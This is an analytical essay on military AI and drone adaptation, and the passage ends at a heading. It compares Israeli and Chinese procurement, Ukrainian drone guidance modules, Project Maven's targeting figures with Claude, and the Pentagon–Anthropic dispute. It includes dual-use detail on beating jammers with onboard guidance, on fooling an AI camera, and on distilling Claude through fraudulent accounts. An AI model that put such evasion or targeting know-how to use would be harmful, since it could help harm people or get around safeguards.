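Israel has a history of inventing weapons that others then build in bulk. Its Harpy, which flies to an enemy radar and destroys it, is more than 30 years old and looks a lot like the Shahed. Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy* (2026) contrasts the Harpy's expensive military-grade parts with the Shahed's cheap civilian ones. Nobody has confirmed that Iran copied the Harpy. Either way, Israel had the idea decades earlier and never turned it into a cheap weapon for mass use. This fits Ding's argument that inventing a technology matters less than spreading it.

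Israel's recent wars on its borders are also weak evidence of how it would adapt against a major power. Hezbollah claimed just over 70 explosive-drone attacks between March and mid-August 2026, whereas one full Russian Rubicon detachment could launch more than 500 drones in a day. Russia can also jam over wide areas and bomb factories. Hezbollah, which assembles its drones in workshops, can do neither on that scale, so Israel can test a new radar for weeks without Hezbollah disrupting the companies that make it.

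But a weaker enemy may not need to keep up. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Hezbollah once helped drive Israel out of southern Lebanon by inflicting steady casualties until the Israeli public lost patience, and that its drone attacks draw on the same strategy. An interceptor that stops half the drones would greatly help the soldiers under attack, but Hezbollah might be able to cause as many casualties as before just by building twice as many $400 drones.

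## China: factories, civilian technology and little recent combat

China has nearly the opposite strengths to Israel. Its factories make most of the world's small drones and many of the parts in other countries' drones, but its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. China keeps its weapons programs much more secret than the United States or Ukraine does, so outsiders have to judge how fast it buys weapons using a small share of its contracts, photographs of new aircraft and foreign governments' estimates.

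### How the PLA buys

China plans military purchases in five-year periods that match its national economic plans, and the current period runs from 2026 to 2030. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, sets the priorities. Its Equipment Development Department oversees research and purchasing, and each service has its own equipment department. In principle, a need that appears in 2027 might have to wait until 2031 for the next plan. Officials can presumably change a plan partway through, but no public figures show how often they do or how long approval takes.

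A few large state-owned companies build most of China's weapons. AVIC makes aircraft, NORINCO makes land weapons, CASC makes missiles and CETC makes military electronics. Historically, only state companies were eligible to supply most major weapons, and the PLA usually picked one without a competition, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Skipping the competition can save the year or more that a large American one takes, but it gives the chosen company little reason to cut costs or try anything new.

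Xi has reorganized the PLA in a way that Curriden (2023), testifying to a US congressional commission, compared to the American reforms of the 1980s. Joint regional commands now control most operations, while the services raise and equip the forces. China has therefore copied the separation between those who fight and those who buy equipment, which Clark and colleagues at the Hudson Institute blame for slow learning in the United States.

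Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies, universities and laboratories to strengthen the military. The PLA publishes tenders that civilian firms can bid on, and the government attracts them with subsidies and tax incentives, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) also lists research funds, shared laboratories, industrial parks and conferences. The policy extends to wartime, and Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judged that China was probably improving its ability to mobilize civilian resources for military use.

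The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is the best example of the policy's success. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon. But Tengden is far from independent of the state. A former deputy chief engineer at a design institute of AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it.

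### Who wins the AI contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract in 2023 or 2024. They looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Number | Reported value of contracts | Average contract |
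|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts, 764, but state-owned companies received 63 percent of the money. State-owned CETC won 90 contracts. The only company without reported state ownership to win at least 20 was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

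McFaul and colleagues also found that all three groups won just over 60 percent of the contracts they bid for, which they take as a sign that state companies face real competition. This evidence is fairly weak, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders and the sample of 338 organizations includes only those that won at least twice. The notices name another 2,229 bidders that never won. If most of those are private companies, the true success rate of private bidders is much lower.

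The contracts are mostly small. The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, about half the budget of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program. That total excludes classified contracts, so it is a poor guide to what the PLA spends on AI. The public contracts show some of what the PLA wants. iFlytek Digital won work on speech processing and translation, the satellite-data company PIESAT on a drone training simulator, and Harbin Engineering University on software that lets a swarm of underwater drones keep its formation.

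A second CSET study, *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), used more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years to study what the PLA asked for rather than what it bought. Many of the requests it examined were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to interfere with satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

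Many of these requests set a deadline of three to six months after the contract is signed. That excludes the time the PLA took to write the request and the time it would need to equip units in useful numbers, so the deadlines don't show that the PLA matches Ukraine's speed. Probasco and colleagues think many projects are cheap experiments, and they found no requests for major weapons. The documents also don't show whether any products worked or whether units adopted them. American prototypes often stall before adoption, and nobody outside China can tell how often Chinese ones do.

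Many requests also require a bidder to have at least three years of experience. A company that opened in January 2025 could not bid on those until January 2028, when its idea could be out of date. The rule probably protects the PLA from companies that exist only on paper, but it also excludes the kind of new company that Ukraine and Israel have learned to use.

Contractors can get around this problem by building on someone else's model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A contractor can install one on a closed network and modify it without negotiating a license. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found about a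 dozen tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

CSET researchers have since found requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and AI models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thinks the PLA and Chinese arms companies have very likely adapted foreign models too. This shows that the PLA can buy commercial AI quickly, but it isn't evidence that the AI has made any unit better at fighting.

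### The claim that China buys five times faster

American officials and commentators often say that China acquires weapons five or six times faster than the United States. The figure comes from a 2022 speech to a contract pricing conference by Major General Cameron Holt, then the US Air Force's head of contracting. Acquisition Talk's *China’s weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States* (2022) quotes Holt introducing the figure with the words "I would tell you anecdotally", and the quoted passage contains no data. TWZ's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official* spread the claim in July 2022, but its headline omitted the word "anecdotally".

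The figure is implausible. Major American programs take about twelve years on average, according to GAO, so a country five to six times faster would need only two to two and a half. China's J-20 stealth fighter took six years just to get from first flight to service. Holt also said that China spends about one dollar for every twenty that the United States spends to get the same capability. China spent an estimated $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to a Washington consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. If Holt's ratio were right, China would have bought about twenty times as much capability as the United States in that one year.

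Fighters allow a better comparison because outsiders can see when they first fly. The Diplomat (2022) gives dates for the first three aircraft below, and 19FortyFive gives the Pentagon's estimate for China's next generation.

| Aircraft | First demonstrator or prototype seen flying | Enters service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 (United States) | September 1990 | 2005 | 15 years |
| F-35 (United States) | October 2000 | 2015 | 15 years |
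| J-20 (China) | January 2011 | March 2017 | 6 years |
| Two new Chinese fighters | December 2024 | Possibly by 2035 | About 10 years |

By this measure, China fielded its first stealth fighter about two and a half times faster than the United States did, but even this comparison overstates China's advantage. The Soviet Union collapsed 15 months after the F-22's demonstrator flew, and the United States lost much of its reason to hurry. The J-20's designers could also study an American aircraft that was already in service, and the first J-20s flew with older engines because the intended one wasn't ready.

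The J-20 also changed often during development. Acquisition Talk's *China iterates twice as fast through military development and fielding cycles* (2021) describes nine visibly different upgrades in the five years after the aircraft's first flight, or one every six or seven months. All nine came before the production version, so they don't show how quickly the PLA can change an aircraft already in service.

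Tai Ming Cheung, who studies the Chinese defense industry at the University of California, San Diego, attributes the speed to a "good enough" model of development, in which China absorbed foreign technology and accepted designs short of the best. He expected costs and delays to grow as China moved on to original designs. The Pentagon's estimate that the two new fighters may take about ten years from first flight to enter service fits that prediction. The American F-47 should make its first flight in 2028, so China may well field its next fighter first even if Chinese development has slowed.

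China's large budget can also make its acquisition seem fast. If two countries each take ten years to develop a ship, but one starts a new design every two years and the other every four, the first will launch new types twice as often. China probably has shorter acquisition cycles than the United States for some weapons. The public evidence supports a cycle a half to a third as long for one fighter, but it is too limited to give an estimate for the PLA as a whole.

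### Where drone parts come from

An FPV drone typically has four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio, a video transmitter and a flight controller, the circuit board that keeps it stable. Chinese companies can sell all of these cheaply because they already make similar parts in huge numbers for hobby drones, phones and electric vehicles. Russia and Ukraine both buy from them.

Ukraine has cut this dependence a good deal. By one estimate, about 38 percent of the parts in its drones were Chinese by 2025. In March of that year, the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 FPV drones built from Ukrainian-made parts. But that percentage may understate the remaining risk. If a drone needs ten kinds of parts and four come only from China, losing those four stops production. A motor made in Ukraine may also contain Chinese magnets, because China makes about nine-tenths of the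 world's strong rare-earth magnets.

The American military can't use many of these suppliers. A 2019 law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras, with a few exceptions. Companies therefore have to find parts elsewhere, and Roblin gave a shortage of those parts as the main reason for late deliveries from the first Gauntlet.

The orders are also too small to solve the shortage. The 22,320 drones in the first round would need about 89,000 motors if each had four. SkyFall, the Ukrainian company that makes 123,000 drones a month, would use that many in under six days. An investor would want much larger and steadier orders before building a motor factory in Ohio. Lifting the ban would probably speed up deliveries now, but the military would then depend on parts that China could cut off at the start of a war.

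China has already shown how that might work. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a large American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and told customers they would get only one battery per drone until it found new suppliers. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them.

The effect of a Chinese cutoff during a war would depend on stocks and on how long the fighting lasted. Suppose a country builds 100,000 drones a month with Chinese motors and has three months' supply of motors in storage. If a replacement factory takes a year to open, the country loses nine months of production, or 900,000 drones. If the war ends within three months, it loses none. Smuggling through other countries would reduce the loss. Russia still gets Western chips this way despite sanctions.

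China has a similar weakness in advanced AI chips. The Department of Defense reports that DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huawei used shell companies to get about two million pieces of silicon for AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. But in a long war, a cutoff of drone parts would hurt the United States or Taiwan sooner than a cutoff of chips would hurt China, because an FPV drone destroys its motors in its first successful attack, while a chip in a data center keeps working for years.

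### Corruption and purges in procurement

The PLA's procurement system has been a central target of Xi's anti-corruption campaign. Li Shangfu ran the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022 and became defense minister in 2023. That July, the department asked the public for tips about corrupt bidding going back to 2017. Li disappeared from public view the following month, and the Communist Party later expelled him.

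The purge then spread through the arms industry. According to the Department of Defense, authorities had investigated or removed at least 26 current and former managers of state arms suppliers. The lead designer of the J-20 and the general manager of his company came under investigation in January 2025. The cases also take a long time. AVIC's head, Tan Ruisong, lost his position in March 2023, but the authorities announced an investigation only in August 2024 and arrested him in March 2025.

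Some of the corruption has produced bad equipment. The Department of Defense blames it for malfunctioning missile silo lids, and possibly for the sinking of a new type of submarine at its pier. *Peace Disease*, a study for CSIS (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), lists falsified training certificates, maintenance records and evaluation reports among the ways corruption might weaken the PLA in wartime.

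False reports could harm adaptation more than faulty lids do. An army that wants to improve a weapon every month has to know which version failed, but an officer who faces prison over a bad purchase has a strong reason to hide the failure. In March 2024, He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained about poor equipment and false reports to the commission. A year later, the authorities reportedly detained him too.

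It's harder to show that the purges have slowed purchasing. The best evidence is from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade. SIPRI found that the arms revenues of the largest Chinese weapons companies fell by 10 percent in 2024, and linked the fall to contracts that officials postponed or cancelled amid corruption allegations. China was still spending heavily on equipment that year, by the consultancy's estimate of $158 billion. The Department of Defense says it can't tell how much the removals have hurt the PLA, which kept making progress toward its 2027 goals. The department thinks the campaign could improve the force in the long run. Jones and colleagues are less sure, because Xi may be choosing replacements for their loyalty.

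The campaign continued in January 2026, when China's defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's other vice chairman. Zhang had run the Equipment Development Department before Li and was one of the few serving senior officers who had fought in Vietnam.

### Central control and lack of combat experience

PLA units have two leaders, a military commander and a political commissar who represents the party. Jones and colleagues expect this arrangement to cause confusion in combat and to discourage officers from acting on their own. They also expect the PLA to have trouble with targets it hasn't planned for, the kind that drone crews in Ukraine hunt every day.

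The PLA seems to share some of these doubts. Probasco and colleagues suggest that it wants AI to help with decisions partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment. Such software might help a headquarters choose targets faster, but it would do much less for a drone crew that needs a different radio and has to ask several levels of command for permission to try one.

However, central control doesn't always prevent adaptation. Russia's army is also highly centralized, but after heavy losses in Ukraine it produced Rubicon and the drone line experiments. China might change as much under the same pressure, but it might not have time in a short war, such as a quick attempt to seize Taiwan.

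*Peace Disease* takes its title from a Chinese phrase for the complacency of an army that hasn't fought for a long time. A soldier who was 20 during China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam turned 67 in 2026. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for the PLA's weaknesses, and many of the people they interviewed serve in rival forces, so their account is one-sided. They acknowledge that China has improved in almost every area and that any military, including the American one, would struggle in a war against another major power. Militaries with combat experience can also be slow to learn, as Israel was in responding to Hezbollah's drones.

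China can learn a lot from other countries' wars. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA is studying both sides of the war in Ukraine and that AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in its exercises. The PLA can learn from this research and its training exchanges with Russia which drones and jammers work, but it would still have to reorganize its units to use them.

The PLA's exercises have become larger and more demanding. In 2024 it twice surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft on short notice, after speeches by Taiwan's president, and two of its aircraft carrier groups trained together for the first time. These exercises are good practice at moving and coordinating a large force. But the PLA had probably prepared the plans long before the speeches, and Taiwan didn't fire on the fleet, jam its communications or quickly change its own methods.

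Some Chinese companies may already have more experience adapting to wartime conditions than the PLA. The engineers who developed the Chinese antennas on Russia's Geran drones have taken part in the technical contest over drone jamming, one of the fastest-moving of the war in Ukraine. There is no public evidence on whether they share what they learned with the PLA, but if they do, the PLA could begin a war with well-tested defenses against jamming.

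## What better AI models add, and how they reach the force

The program that steers a Ukrainian drone through the last few hundred meters of an attack runs on a module smaller than a bar of soap, while the language models that help American headquarters sort intelligence need a data center. The drone's model is limited by weight, battery power and a shortage of training data. Most of those limits don't apply to the headquarters model, but it is useful only if officials allow it onto classified networks, give it classified data and agree on terms with the company that makes it. A better model can therefore help a great deal in one of these uses and very little in the other.

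### Guidance for the last kilometer

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) explains how the guidance modules work. After the pilot picks a target in the video and flips a switch, one algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone into it. Many Russian jammers cover only the 200 to 300 meters around a tank or gun, so a drone that locks on from farther away no longer needs its radio link when it reaches the jammed area.

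The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one such module. According to DroneXL (2026), the operator can pick a target from up to 1,000 meters away. At 80 km/h, a drone covers that distance in 45 seconds. The company's own drone can fly up to 30 kilometers, so the software would handle about the final 3 percent of a full-length flight, where jamming does the most harm.

Steckler prices these guidance modules at $300 per drone, but that appears to be the price of a different module. In the article Steckler cites, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the $300 module spots Shaheds in a thermal camera's picture and leaves the flying to the pilot. The guidance module adds only 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone. The company's drone sells for about $480 with the module installed, so the module's share would be roughly $45 to $80. That fits the $50 to $100 that CSIS reported, and it strengthens Steckler's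 argument about low cost.

Steckler also reports that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figures come from the CSIS study, which relied on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and manufacturers. Several interviewees agreed on them, but nobody ran a controlled trial, and some interviewees make the equipment. A drone also counts as reaching its target if it lands within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

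The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. The same study puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent without the module. An ordinary crew that went from 15 to 75 percent would succeed five times as often, while an expert who went from 40 to 75 percent would succeed not quite twice as often. The Fourth Law itself claims an improvement of two to four times. The module may help most by making average crews nearly as good as the best ones, since soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

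Even a much smaller improvement would be worth the money. A $420 drone that succeeds 15 percent of the time costs $2,800 per success. With the module, a $480 drone that succeeds 75 percent of the time costs $640 per success. If the true rate were only 40 percent, each success would cost $1,200, still less than half the cost without the module.

### Why drones use small models

Steckler's third figure, the 30 percent gap between object detectors for small devices and laboratory versions, apparently comes from Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review of a popular family of detection programs. In its September 2026 revision, the smallest new model scores 42.3 on a standard set of test images and the largest scores 60.4, which is again a gap of 30 percent. (The score reflects how many objects a model finds and how accurately it marks their positions.)

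But both of these are laboratory results. The large model takes nearly four times as long per image on the same powerful graphics card, so the gap shows what a drone gives up by carrying a smaller model, but not how well either model would find a camouflaged truck through smoke. Steckler describes US Marines who got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A larger model trained on the same pictures might have missed them too.

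Putting a language model on a drone is much harder. *General-Purpose Aerial Intelligent Agents Empowered by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a drone computer that ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 at five to six tokens (words or parts of words) a second while drawing up to 220 watts. At that speed, a 100-token answer takes about 18 seconds, during which a drone flying at 80 km/h travels about 400 meters. Reasoning models often generate far more than 100 tokens before they answer. The delay could be acceptable on a large reconnaissance drone that circles for hours, but it is too long for an FPV drone chasing a truck.

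Ukrainian engineers have mostly chosen small models trained on small sets of relevant pictures. A Ministry of Defence team called Avengers, which analyzes drone footage, found that several specialized models were much more accurate than one general model. Small models are also quick to retrain. Zvook, a network of microphones that recognizes drones by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Its engineers can then update every station remotely. The quality of a model on this kind of equipment depends heavily on how recent its data is, so a force that iterates quickly will also tend to have better models.

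Good software also doesn't help if a drone fails for other reasons. Skydio, the American drone maker, had been developing automatic tracking since 2014, but the older drones it sent to Ukraine used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers easily defeated them. Skydio employees made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, and the resulting drone can resist jamming and fly without GPS.

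Software is harder to copy than hardware. CSIS found that an enemy can reproduce a captured drone's hardware in weeks, but encryption makes its AI software much slower to reverse engineer. A lead in guidance software might therefore outlast a lead in antennas or airframes, unless the enemy develops similar software independently.

Onboard guidance has spread slowly, given its success rates. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In September 2025 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, expected most frontline drones to have similar autonomy within six to nine months. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that many FPV drones had some AI but that most were still only as good as their pilots. Part of the delay comes from the engineering work of adapting the technology to each drone. One Ukrainian company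 told CSIS that fitting its module to a new drone model takes several weeks to a month, and Ukraine has hundreds of models.

### What Maven's numbers measure

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the project's main product, a program that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone video. A user can check a possible target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result. Officers previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

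This software reportedly raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with Claude. Steckler, CSIS and GZERO Media (2026) each report some or all of these figures, but they all seem to rely on one interview, which the journalist Katrina Manson conducted with an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for the book *Project Maven*, so they probably don't corroborate each other.

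The numbers also count targets processed, and the military strikes far fewer. American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day, or 7 percent of what Maven could reportedly process. At the peak, on the first day, they struck more than 1,000, and computer vision alone could have processed nearly that many. The extra capacity may still have helped, because officers reject many candidates and a mobile missile launcher has to be found before it moves. But aircraft, munitions and human approval probably limited the bombing more than software speed did.

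Maven's effect on staffing is easier to interpret. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) said the smaller team could "even exceed" the older one's performance. An exercise is easier than a war, but the reduction would still be large even if the exercises overstated it considerably. Most of it came before Claude, since Palantir and Anthropic didn't announce that they would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024.

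Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's first director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If collecting became instantaneous, the same analyst could do about 33 times as much analysis without working any faster. A model that only doubled the speed of analysis would save 1.5 percent of the working day.

Maven is therefore evidence for both sides of the debate. People who think model quality matters more can point out that adding a language model to an existing system reportedly multiplied its output by five, which no reform of the acquisition rules has done. Those who put more weight on organizations can answer that Claude had a working system to speed up only because the Pentagon had spent seven years connecting data feeds, labeling pictures and training users. An army that downloaded an equally good model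 without doing any of this work would have a chatbot with no access to battlefield data.

The fivefold increase is also the gain from having a language model over having none, so the Maven figures can't show how much a better model adds. A fairer test of model quality would put Claude and a model six months older into the same system and compare the results. If the system handled 4,500 targets a day with the older model, being at the frontier would add very little.

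The figures also don't show whether the extra targets were good ones. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor, but Manson describes an artillery targeter who was skeptical at first and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Approving targets this way would still raise the count, so a higher count isn't necessarily an improvement.

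Maven moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and its parts have belonged to three Pentagon organizations. In March 2026, nine years after the project began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for it and a related system. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 by May 2026.

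### From public release to a classified network

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy sets a 30-day deadline for fielding new models, which used to take far longer. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Elbaum (2026) estimates in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that companies now release a new frontier model every four to six months. At the GPT-4 pace, a model would be three or four generations out of date by the time it arrived.

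Security approval is usually one of the main obstacles. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to grant an authority to operate, accepting the risk that the software leaks data or gives an attacker a way in. An office that distrusts another's review may repeat it. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy calls for offices to recognize one another's approvals quickly. Some secret networks have no connection to the internet, so engineers have to install the model on separate computers and repeat the work for each update.

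The military also needs a contract that covers the intended use, and then data for the model. The Department of War gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data, including those already required by a 2021 order. Holland & Knight notes that an office refusing a request for data must justify the refusal to the Pentagon's technology chief within seven days. A catalog doesn't make the data usable, however. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. A Navy official said the service was capturing only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce.

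People then have to learn to use the model. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* lists GenAI.mil, which gives personnel access to advanced generative models, as one way to carry out the strategy. A clerk can use a general chatbot to summarize a regulation without much training, but an intelligence officer who wants a model to compare last night's drone footage with radio intercepts needs a system like Maven to support it. A model could count as deployed under the 30-day rule in either case, although the second takes much more work.

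The speed of this process determines how much an army gains from a lead in AI. The age of a model in use is its developer's lag behind the frontier plus the time the military takes to field it. For example, the United States might use the newest American models while a rival uses open-weight models that are three months behind.

| US fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Age of US model | Age of rival's model | Result |
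|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | 18 months | 9 months | Rival ahead by 9 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | US ahead by 3 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | 9 months | US ahead by 8 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | US ahead by 3 months |

The rival's fielding times are invented, but the table shows why the 30-day rule could matter more than a somewhat better model. At the GPT-4 pace, American units would be using older AI than a rival that had never led in developing it.

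The rule also multiplies the testing work. A new version can lose abilities that the previous one had, so a workflow that officers relied on in May might fail in June. Elbaum thinks the Pentagon is already updating models faster than it can test them, and proposes automated checks that would block any update that breaks something the old version did well. The Pentagon requires its main AI projects to report each month on how quickly they deploy and update software. Those reports would be more useful if they also included the number of updates officials had to withdraw.

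### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a contract dispute put the Pentagon's access to its main frontier model at risk. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Maven had used only Claude for its language features. While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. It also wanted to remove restrictions it had previously accepted on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Anthropic refused both changes.

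The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires defense contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. As of June 2026, Anthropic was challenging the designation in court with mixed results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply models for classified networks, but it was unclear which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

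The Pentagon has reason to resist such restrictions, since a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has some control over how the country fights. But removing them from the contract could leave few other limits on a new technology. CSIS found in its study of Ukraine that the legal boundaries of autonomous weapons vary by country and remain largely undefined.

The dispute also showed the risk to a force of depending on one model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. Palantir says its software can work with many models. Both claims could be true, because the software might accept another company's model in a day while security approval took months. Keeping a second model approved and tested would cost more,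 but it would let the military change suppliers without starting the process again.

Militaries can also use open-weight models. Once a military has downloaded one, the developer can't withdraw it or change how it behaves. That partly makes up for these models being a few months behind the leading ones, especially for a military that expects to lose its suppliers in a war.

### How long a lead lasts

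Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain and research scientist at West Point, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that no country can keep an AI breakthrough to itself for long. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but enriched uranium is so hard to get that only nine countries have built a bomb. AI developers publish many of their methods, and researchers take unpublished ones with them when they change jobs. AI chips are much easier to get than enriched uranium, even under export controls.

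Dotterrer says that open-weight models are about three months behind the best models and that frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within a year. Elbaum cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the top American model's lead over the top Chinese model on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

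The gap is small partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The developer only needs to be able to ask the stronger model questions, so banning chip exports doesn't prevent distillation. Elbaum cites Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests. Elbaum thinks distillation very likely explains a significant part of China's progress, but concedes that its share is hard to measure and that other factors are also helping China catch up.

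Elbaum wants Pentagon staff to work inside AI companies to learn what the next models can do. Elbaum also wants the government to pay a company to delay the public release of an important model while the military puts it to use. A recent executive order already created a way for the government to get some models up to 30 days before release. Rivals can start distilling a model within days of its release, but Elbaum argues that they would still need time to train and deploy their copy, and by then the United States would be launching the next model.

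That answer works only if the military can field a model during the delay. If fielding takes a year, one month of early access makes little difference. Companies might also refuse, since they could lose customers, employees and their lead over competitors during a delay of a few months. While an American company waited, a foreign one could release something just as good.

Dotterrer concludes that adoption speed will decide who benefits, which is close to Ding's argument about spreading a technology rather than inventing it. The Army's treatment of its AI specialists shows how hard fast adoption is. The Army sends officers to study AI at Carnegie Mellon University and then put what they learn to use. But the program takes four years, and participants miss assignments they need for promotion, so they do worse than officers in the Army as a whole. Dotterrer was in the first group and so has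 a personal interest. Officers who understand both artillery and machine learning are much harder to acquire quickly than a model, whose weights can cross a border in minutes, because they take years to train and may then leave for a software company.

### Where the frontier still matters

A short lead matters most when the leading side can finish something important before the other catches up. Cyber operations are probably the clearest case, because a flaw in an enemy's software is useful only until the enemy finds and repairs it.

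Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in a widely used router in March, and open-weight models become good enough to find it in June. The side with the frontier model has three months to fix its own routers and break into the enemy's. If it copies the enemy's war plans in May, the enemy can't undo that by getting a better model in June. But the leading side benefits defensively only if it updates its own routers quickly. If it takes nine months to repair the routers on its ships, those routers will be exposed from June to December.

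For many other tasks, a weaker model may be good enough. Once two models can both reliably count the trucks in a satellite picture, a higher score on a mathematics test won't improve either army's count. Computing power may then matter more, since it determines how many pictures each side can examine. Elbaum estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. With equally good models, the United States could run about five times as many copies as China, provided its military could get access to the chips and connect them to its data.

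Frontier models could also speed up weapons development. CSIS thinks the government may be using Anthropic's coding tools to write Maven's software, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. Michael has praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding. If a better model lets engineers write a drone's new guidance software in days instead of weeks, then model quality contributes to speed of adaptation, and the two are no longer rival explanations.

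How much a better AI model contributes depends on the rest of the update cycle. Suppose a drone update takes 14 days: six to write the software, three to test it and five to deliver it to units. A model that halves the writing time shortens the cycle to 11 days. Even if the model wrote the software instantly, eight days would remain, and an army would have to shorten testing or delivery to go faster.

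## What shorter testing and review put at risk

An army could shorten that 14-day update further by skipping the three days of testing. The risk depends on what the tests would have found. A drone that misses its target wastes a few hundred dollars, but one that attacks its own crew can kill them. Tests and reviews serve at least five purposes, and an army can speed them up much more safely for some purposes than for others.

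### What reviews are for

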